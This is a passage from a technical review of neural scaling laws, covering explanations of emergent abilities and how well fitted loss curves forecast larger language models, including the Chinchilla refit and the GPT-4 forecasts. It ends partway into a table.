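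Barkeshli and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with fixed exponents. With the same network design, the exponent for model size fell from 0.98 on bigram text to 0.50 on web text. Under the universality hypothesis, only the coefficient should have changed, unless bigram text falls outside the class of data that the hypothesis covers. Liu and Gore are right, however, to cite these results as evidence that power laws can arise without power laws in the data.

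### An experiment that could separate them

A useful experiment would vary the amount of text and the number of training steps separately. Experimenters could choose several corpora with very different values of γ/(2β), record the predicted exponents and fitting ranges in advance, and treat the floor the same way throughout. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts that, with plenty of training steps, the exponent for the amount of text will differ between corpora. The universality hypothesis predicts that, with plenty of text, the exponent for training time will be 1/3 in all of them once the logits have spread far enough. The two predictions are compatible, but either could fail.

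An easier test is to cut TinyStories into blocks of 16 tokens and shuffle them, so that nothing outside a block helps to predict the next token in it. By Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the loss should stop improving soon after the usable context reaches the length of a block. With blocks of 64 tokens, this should happen only when the model has about 11.5 times as much text (4^(2 × 0.88)). This prediction doesn't depend on γ, so it uses no measurements from a trained network.

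There seems to be no published test of γ/(2β) on a third corpus. Lufkin and colleagues measured only the decay of uncertainty, not the correlations or the scaling of newly trained models. Computer code and proofs written for the proof checker Lean may be good places to test it next, because they found that the benefit of doubling the context didn't follow a single power law in either. It stayed flat up to about 1,000 bytes in code and peaked at a few hundred bytes in Lean. If correlations in code fall as a simple power of distance, the theory implies that the loss curve of a model trained on code should bend on a log-log plot, by an amount that can be calculated in advance. With a fixed exponent, the curve would be straight once the floor is subtracted.

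## Emergent abilities explained by the metric or by a loss threshold

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly as they got bigger. GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right until it had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

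Size alone couldn't explain this. With 62 billion parameters, PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, each more than twice as large, were still near chance. Wei and colleagues also suspected that the scoring was partly responsible. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell across model sizes where the score stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict at what size the score would rise.

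### The metric account

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, so

accuracy ≈ p^L

When the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 2 to 0.5.

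Schaeffer and colleagues got p from an assumed power law for the loss per token, using p = e^(−loss). They chose the power law for illustration and acknowledge that errors aren't really independent. Because the p in their theoretical curves wasn't measured on any model, the curves' resemblance to published jumps means little. Calculating p from the accuracy would be circular, since any accuracy gives a p that fits it. For example, an accuracy of 11% on ten-token answers gives p = 0.80. One could instead measure p on one-token answers and use it to predict the accuracy on longer ones.

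The 11% accuracy follows from treating errors as independent. If a model with p = 0.80 makes all its mistakes in the same fifth of its answers, its accuracy is 80%.

The paper derives three predictions from the formula before testing them on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance should improve smoothly with model size when the metric counts wrong tokens. Even the small models should beat chance on exact match if the test set is large enough. Accuracy should fall roughly geometrically as answers get longer. The results agreed with all three predictions.

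The prediction about smoothness was the least risky, because others had already seen losses improve smoothly while scores stayed flat. Four model sizes are also too few to judge smoothness well, especially as the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one. The prediction about test sets was better, because extra questions wouldn't have helped if the small models had lacked the ability completely. A model with p = 0.5 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on 100 questions but get about 10 right out of 10,000. For answer length, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the shape of the curves with the formula. It would have been stricter to put a measured p into p^L and compare the result with the actual score.

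Schaeffer and colleagues made two more predictions about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, though the results were already public. They predicted that emergence would depend mainly on the metric and would disappear under a smoother one. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the cases that Jason Wei had identified by hand. That percentage is weaker evidence if most tasks use those two metrics anyway. On several tasks, LaMDA's jumps in performance disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

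The vision experiments were demonstrations rather than predictions. They prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps seen in language models. In one experiment, networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply. In another, a network got credit only if it recognised every handwritten digit in a set. We can calculate this jump beforehand because the digits are independent. A network that recognises 80% of single digits will get five out of five about 33% of the time.

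### Where the metric account is weaker

Jumps in multiple-choice scores are harder for this account to explain because each answer is only one token, so p^L doesn't produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the score for a single question is a step function that changes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score improves smoothly and the benchmark measures how often it exceeds a threshold.

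But a test has many questions, and they may cross the threshold at different model sizes. Suppose the hidden score rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in model size and is normally distributed across questions. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the share of questions above the threshold rises from 16% to 84% when the model gets 1.6 times larger. If the standard deviation is 1, the same rise takes a model 100 times larger. The metric explains a sharp jump only if the spread is small, so the explanation needs a measurement of the spread that doesn't come from the jump itself.

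The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some jumps remain under other metrics, including on modular arithmetic and periodic table tasks. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench. This score divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cut-off despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

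Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from the analysis, and their arithmetic tests support this conclusion well. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) study emergent abilities in terms of pretraining loss, the loss on the general text a model learns from, instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 sets of questions.

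On eight of these, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), GSM8K (school maths problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues read the loss threshold of 2.2 off the same performance curves it is supposed to explain, so for any one task it would be circular to say that the ability appeared because the loss fell below 2.2. But the same threshold appeared for four tasks and for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, which is evidence for it because the values could have differed. The four tasks are two similar pairs, though, so they provide less independent support than four unrelated tasks would.

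The agreement across model sizes is more useful. When Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss, models of different sizes followed the same curve, but on most tasks the models didn't do so when performance was plotted against training compute. One could use their data to take the threshold from the two smaller models and predict when the 32-billion-parameter model would start to improve, though Du and colleagues don't present their results this way.

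Such a prediction would need a precise threshold. Their formula uses the threshold and a scaling law to calculate the model size at which an ability should appear. Suppose that, for a given amount of data, the loss has a floor of 1.8 and the part above the floor falls as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.34. If the threshold is 2.15 instead of 2.2, the model has to be almost 50% larger.

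Du and colleagues also replied to Schaeffer's group. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without the models learning anything about the questions. With four equally common answers, a model that ignores the question and always picks A gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that ignores it and gives each option 25% gets 0.75 (lower is better). Du and colleagues calculated chance levels for four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer's group had found smooth improvement, and found that only the largest model beat chance. This result relies on their guess about how Schaeffer's group had scaled the scores, but they are right that a model doesn't yet have an ability if its score improves smoothly without beating chance.

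### Does 2.2 carry over?

There is no reason to expect 2.2 to be the threshold for other model families, because pretraining loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Losses from different text collections therefore aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring every model's loss on one public text collection and adjusting for vocabulary size.

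They also looked at LLaMA and Pythia, where loss again predicted performance on several easier tasks. But they couldn't test the threshold with either family, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the LLaMA researchers hadn't published performance curves for those benchmarks.

Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Shin and colleagues, who found that when the training text changes, a lower loss doesn't always mean better learning from examples in the prompt. A threshold found with one data mixture might therefore not hold for another, even if the loss is measured the same way.

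The evidence from new tasks is slightly better, because three BIG-Bench tasks also had visible turning points. However, the theory doesn't determine which tasks will have a threshold. MMLU has one, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, doesn't. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder, which is plausible, but testing this would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether the curve starts flat.

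### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the Chinchilla scaling law and ask what it implies for skills. Under that law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. Like the quantization model, their theory assumes separate skills, but they don't try to derive the scaling exponent from those skills.

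It assumes that each short piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions added to each piece test whether a model understands it. For example, in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the question might be who feared violence. A key assumption is that the loss on these questions closely follows the excess loss on ordinary text.

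As the excess loss falls, the model makes mistakes on fewer pieces. Each piece combines skills at random, which limits how concentrated these mistakes can be in a few skills. If each piece uses eight skills and the model fails on 10% of pieces, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 31% for at least 80% of skills. If it fails on 5%, the limit drops to about 17%.

To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join pieces of text in twos. A model that fails on 5% of single pieces fails on at most 10% of joined ones, so the 31% limit now applies to pairs. In this theory, a tenfold scale-up extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, a second extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 10^27 groups of eight, far too many for any training set to contain.

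This derivation isn't circular, because the scaling law comes from losses, while the outcome is success on combinations of skills. But it describes gradual improvement, not a sudden jump. It also gives only lower bounds on performance, so a model that improves faster than expected can't refute it. Since nobody has a list of the skills or knows k for real text, it would be hard to show that a model had fallen below them.

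### Testing combinations

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). A model gets a topic, such as sewing, and k random language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and a simple logical argument, and has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all of the skills. The table shows how often GPT-4, as grader, gave models full marks on the best of three attempts.

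| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Larger LLaMA-2 models could generally combine more skills, as the theory suggests, though the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion one with three or four. Yu and colleagues don't test the doubling rate. If performance followed it, the 70-billion model should do about as well with four skills as the 7-billion model does with two. It scored 0%, compared with 5% for the 7-billion model. LLaMA-2 70B, a more lenient grader, gave them 40% and 53%.

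This does not refute the theory. The LLaMA-2 models shared their training data, so only the number of parameters grew tenfold, and the test requires models to write text rather than answer questions about it. The theory also relates lower limits, rather than actual scores, to each other.

The best evidence from Skill-Mix comes from skill combinations that GPT-4 probably hadn't seen in training. With stricter grading and only rarer skills, GPT-4 got full marks on 8% of requests to combine six skills. Yu and colleagues estimated that at most 0.1% of such combinations of six skills and a topic appeared in its training text, so most of its successes must have been new. The estimate uses a public text collection as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data and assumes that skills occur independently, but even if it were ten times too low, most of the successful combinations would still be new.

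### Differences between random seeds

Most scaling plots show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing almost completely.

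A jump can then be partly due to luck. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a sudden improvement, a 32% chance of seeing no change and a 4% chance of seeing the ability disappear. The average score over many runs rises only from 20% to 80% of a successful run's score.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. This is a problem for the metric account, because the difference between success and failure wasn't just an effect of exact-match scoring. Any explanation with a fixed critical size also has a problem, because some runs could succeed once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes.

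For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around or above 25%. Much of this difference came from whether the models had learned the answer format, since random guessing gives 25%. The clusters also appeared in the loss.

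The probability of success comes from the outcomes, so at any one size it only describes them. To predict with it, one would have to estimate how it changes over several sizes and then test the estimate on new runs at another size. Otherwise, one could attribute any unexpected curve to an unlucky seed.

### What changes inside the network

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in when an ability appears. It used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten seeds did at each size from 160 million parameters up, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right token jumped when attention patterns useful for the task appeared.

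The test of whether the patterns caused the jump was to copy the attention patterns of 16 heads into the previous saved version of the model, which had not yet learned the task. This recovered most of the improvement. But those 16 heads were chosen because they raised the probability of the right answer the most when copied individually. Trying the same heads on new examples would be a stronger test. The patterns also come from a model that has already learned the task, so they can't be used to predict when it will do so.

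Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task avoids this problem because they know the right pattern in advance. A network receives 16 bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The loss fell in sudden steps as the network learned one output bit at a time. When they added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This is good evidence that finding the pattern causes the delay. But they didn't calculate beforehand when the steps would occur, and the network learned the bits in different orders with different seeds.

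*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain these jumps, but the paper doesn't predict where they should occur.

The metric account makes it easiest to calculate where the jump should occur. Exact-match accuracy on an answer of L tokens should reach 50% when per-token accuracy p = 0.5^(1/L), which is 0.87 for five tokens and 0.93 for ten. Someone who measured p on short answers at several model sizes could predict the size at which longer answers should reach 50%, before scoring any longer answers. A large error in that prediction would show how much the assumption that token errors are independent matters.

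### The score people care about

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responded to the metric account by arguing that exact match is often what people want. If you ask for 15 + 23, you want 38, and partial credit for 37 isn't much use. A smoother metric would be valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but Wei hadn't seen substantial evidence that it could. On one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss had a large kink.

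This seems right as a practical point, and it is consistent with the arithmetic behind p^L. A smooth curve for p can still give a poor forecast of accuracy, because small errors in p compound across tokens. If we predict p = 0.93 and the true value is 0.95, we predict 48% accuracy on a ten-token answer instead of 60%, and 2.7% on a 50-token answer instead of 7.7%. When outcomes also differ between seeds, a forecast would have to give a probability of success as well as a score.

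In Wei's most striking examples, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. Wei doubted that a different metric would make these curves smooth. Variation between random seeds might explain some of them. Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs didn't get worse.

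A prediction that states in advance where a jump will occur can be clearly refuted. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) predicted that a behaviour called advice restraint would emerge between particular model sizes, such as the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. It measured the change with Cliff's delta, the chance that the larger model scores higher on a random comparison minus the chance that it scores lower. Even the more lenient standard required a delta of at least 0.50, but the four model families tested gave 0.05, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.40. Another trait, emotional calibration, did show jumps, at sizes that differed between families. The researchers picked out this trait after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be tested on other models.

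## Forecasts made by extending fitted curves

Engineers planning a large training run seldom rely on a theory of why loss falls. They train small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known of these curves to more than 400 language models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants estimated from the losses. E is the loss floor, and the other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data. With 400 models and only five constants, a close fit is some evidence for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't guarantee that larger models will follow it.

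### Why a close fit can extrapolate badly

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to 240 of these models and got quite different constants. They recovered the models' losses from the colours of the dots in a published chart.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

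Putting both sets into the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 |

At 1 billion parameters, well inside the fitted range, the two curves are indistinguishable. Over a limited range, a curve with a low floor and a shallow slope looks much like one with a high floor and a steep slope. At 1 trillion parameters, the predicted losses differ by 0.08, which is more than the 0.06 of loss that the refit predicts above its floor.

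*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent also causes larger prediction errors the further the curve is extended. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted excess loss is off by about 5% at ten times the fitted range and by 20% at 10,000 times. The usual measures of fit are little help in detecting extrapolation errors. In *Skaling* (2026), the five-constant formula had an R² above 0.99 on two collections of training runs, but its errors far beyond the fitted range were about three times as large as those within it on one collection and about six times as large on the other.

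### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Jared Kaplan and co-authors had answered this question in 2020, also by extending fitted curves. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's group found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's advice makes the model about 155 times larger, and Hoffmann's makes it about 32 times larger.

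The older curve came mostly from models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and every run used the same learning-rate schedule regardless of length. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) review later work in *(Mis)Fitting* that traces the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule, other training settings and how each group counted parameters. So the first widely used forecast of this kind failed for reasons that had little to do with the formula.

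Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. It did worse on only four of 62 BIG-Bench tasks.

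This was an out-of-sample test, because the model didn't exist when they made the forecast, and the older advice implied the opposite result. But it tested which model would be better, not a predicted loss. It also involved only two large models, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, and Chinchilla had other advantages, including a better optimiser. The test couldn't show whether 70 billion parameters was the best size either, because with either set of constants, the formula predicts that a 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have a loss within about 0.004 of Chinchilla's.

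### Errors in the original fit

Hoffmann's group estimated the best allocation in three ways. The first two compared models directly at given amounts of compute. Only the third used the five-constant formula, and its result differed from theirs. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula's fitted constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at this scale, whereas Chinchilla used 20.

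The main cause was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the search stopped before finding the best constants. One of the lead researchers on the original paper confirmed the mistake. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made things worse, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical data set of 100 billion tokens.

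The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported a suspiciously narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The constants hardly moved from their starting values during the repeated refits that should have measured the uncertainty.

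With the corrected constants, the formula puts the best model size for Gopher's compute at about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on allocating compute holds under various changes to the analysis. This is not very surprising, because sizes near the optimum give almost the same loss.

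The fitted constants are much less reliable. Correcting an error in the fitting program raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37, so a theory of the exponent that predicted 0.28 was matching the result of that error.

### How fitting choices change the answer

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Most did not report checking the law in any meaningful way, and only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

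They also refitted the formula to three sets of training runs, changing one choice at a time. The recommended ratio of data to parameters shifted considerably when they removed the largest models from their own data, and when they fitted only models on one side of 20 tokens per parameter. For large amounts of compute, fitting models with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18, and fitting those with 22 or more gave an optimum above 22. In each case, the recommended ratio reflected the range the researchers had chosen to explore.

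The starting point of the search also affected the result. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that began at the published constants ended close to them, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replication that begins at the published constants may therefore confirm them without testing them. This is close to a circular fit, though nobody has used the outcome to set a constant.

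*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats it as unavoidable that many sets of constants fit the data about equally well, and proposes a way to find the range of predictions they give. Reporting that range seems more honest than forecasting from a single curve.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made before GPT-4 finished training. The first was of its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained by the same methods, none of which used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began and used no partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

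The second forecast was for GPT-4's pass rate, the share of attempts that work, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. OpenAI based its predictions on models trained with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and registered them before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the report, was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

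Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because one can't estimate a pass rate for a problem that small models never solve. But those are the problems where an ability might suddenly emerge. The forecast therefore shows that performance can be predictable once small models succeed occasionally, but it provides little evidence about performance before that point.

OpenAI also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the pass rate itself. A model that solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10% has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both in 30% of attempts, but its average pass rate is 50% rather than 30%. A good forecast of the average logarithm can therefore leave the average pass rate uncertain.

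Extending a fitted curve could have misled forecasters on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the result. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The loss forecast is impressive for how far it extrapolated, but it is a single success. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data. OpenAI had also designed its training system to behave predictably at different scales, so the forecast tested that engineering as much as it tested the curve.

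### Predicting one score from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests instead of training their own models. They found that three combined measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores. They then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these measures to the score on another task, and extended the curve to stronger models.

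Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in the first version of their paper, in May 2024, and promised to check them after four months. By September they had 20 newer models to test the formulas on, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted performance well on four tasks that Jason Wei's group had listed as emergent, two of them arithmetic. They also gave reasonable forecasts for school maths problems, though Ruan and colleagues describe the one for models that answer without writing out their reasoning as "a bit off". Forecasts based on training compute were less accurate.

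Because the formulas were public, this record is easier to check than OpenAI's. But each prediction uses the new model's own scores on other, standard tests, so it can't be made until the model exists. To forecast a model that hasn't been built, one would also have to predict those scores from its compute, and the relationship between the two differs between model families. Some of the predictions also weren't very risky, since a strong new model was likely to be good at subtracting three-digit numbers.

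The forecast was weaker for the task of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where Wei had seen a kink even in the loss. The curve correctly predicted that performance would improve, but didn't match how the improvement unfolded. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the standard tests don't cover this skill.

### Seeing an ability before it appears

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried the harder problem of forecasting an ability while every available model is still near chance. They fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher pretraining loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and with more fine-tuning data, improvement starts at a higher loss still.

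Snell and colleagues measured how the turning point moves with the amount of data, fitted a curve, and extended it down to the few examples in a prompt. In effect, they forecast the kind of loss threshold that Du and colleagues had read from finished performance curves. They fitted the curve to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold.

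| Task | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, so these are held-out tests, not forecasts of future models. Snell and colleagues also compared different formulas on the same four tasks, and the one they used generally did best on them. The method has some independent support, because it correctly predicted that a second series of models, trained on different text, would improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first did.

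The allowed error of 0.1 is fairly generous. For APPS, a difficult programming test on which all the LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero, the method predicted a threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. Reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues couldn't check this because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

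Snell and colleagues point out that a horizon of two to four times is short compared with the thousandfold horizon of the HumanEval forecast. In the HumanEval case, however, OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems sometimes.

### Tasks that don't follow a curve

Scores on many tasks don't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

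The trend also depended on experimental details that seem minor. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one text collection looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one research group's experiments and changed direction in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text.

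The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, so it isn't the chance that any given forecast will work. Some apparent failures also come from looking at too narrow a range of loss. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend, but the other group's models, which covered more levels of loss, showed a clear one.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option 40% and the other three 20% each gets the question right, but if it still gives the right option 40% and gives one wrong option 45%, it gets the question wrong. Forecasting the probability of the right answer is therefore not enough to forecast the score.

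### Forecast checks from 2026

In the cleanest recent check, from particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models and then trained five more, using up to 113 times as much compute as any in the fit. All five losses were within 0.66% of the prediction, and the average error was 0.26%. Stating errors as percentages of the total loss can make a forecast look better than it is, though, because the floor is usually the largest part of the total. For a model like Chinchilla, an error of 1% in the total would be about 13% of the loss above the floor.

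Delphi, a set of 88 language-model training runs from Will Held and the Marin Community, allows a longer extrapolation. All the runs follow one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several methods to 81 of them and predicted the other seven, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute as any of the 81. The paper also lists the Delphi team's own earlier forecast.

| Method | Average error in loss on the seven runs |
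|---|---|
| Five-constant Chinchilla formula | 0.149 |
| XGBoost, a general method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
| Delphi team's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN, a general predictor for tables of data | 0.009 |

TabPFN predicted only the difference between the formula and the true loss. Without the formula, its error was 0.053. Its error on the largest run was 0.032, several times its error on the others, so the average doesn't show how accuracy falls with extrapolation distance.

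Converting a loss forecast into a test score adds another source of error. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found, also on Delphi, that predictions of accuracy are very sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same pretraining loss could therefore end up with quite different abilities.

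Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoid some of this by forecasting a ceiling, a score that few models with a given amount of pretraining compute should exceed. They fitted the ceiling to earlier generations of models and tested it on later releases. On four of six tests, the share of new models under the ceiling was within 2% of what they expected. In maths the ceiling kept rising, so a curve fitted to older models would have set it too low.

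### Prediction without a mechanism

When a curve fitted to models trained with 1/10,000 of the compute accurately predicts the final loss of a much larger model, the match is unlikely to be luck, because a bend in the trend anywhere between them would probably have made the forecast wrong. This is good evidence that loss keeps falling smoothly as long as the training recipe stays the same, but not for any particular explanation of why it does.

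Other formulas can pass the same test. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law and a formula with squared logarithms to the smaller Chinchilla models, then used both to predict 23 larger ones. The power law had an average error of 1.34%, compared with 0.79% for the squared-logarithm formula. It forecast better even though its quadratic curve eventually reverses direction and so can't be right at every scale. Predictors with no theory of learning, such as TabPFN, can also do well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports another, a neural network that predicted test scores better than the usual S-shaped curves, even for unfamiliar model families.

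Hoffmann and colleagues say that the fitted constant E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, but E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 in the refit without any new evidence about language. Treating E as a property of text would require measuring that property independently of the loss curve.

A successful forecast does not favour one theory of the exponent over another. Explanations based on the dimension of the data, the frequency of skills and the statistics of text all predict power laws, so a power law that holds supports them about equally. Stronger evidence for a theory could come from using it to improve the forecast. One test would be to calculate the exponent from the training text, fit only the other constants to small models, and compare the resulting forecast for a large model with one in which the exponent was also fitted. Errors in the exponent matter more the further a curve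 is extended, so the right value should make a visible difference at 300 times the fitted compute.

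## How common circular fits are and which measurements avoid them

Several of the eight explanations have done well on small artificial problems but less well on ordinary networks. For each explanation, this table shows the test that comes closest to the networks people use.

| Explanation | Key quantity | Source of its value | Held out | Result |
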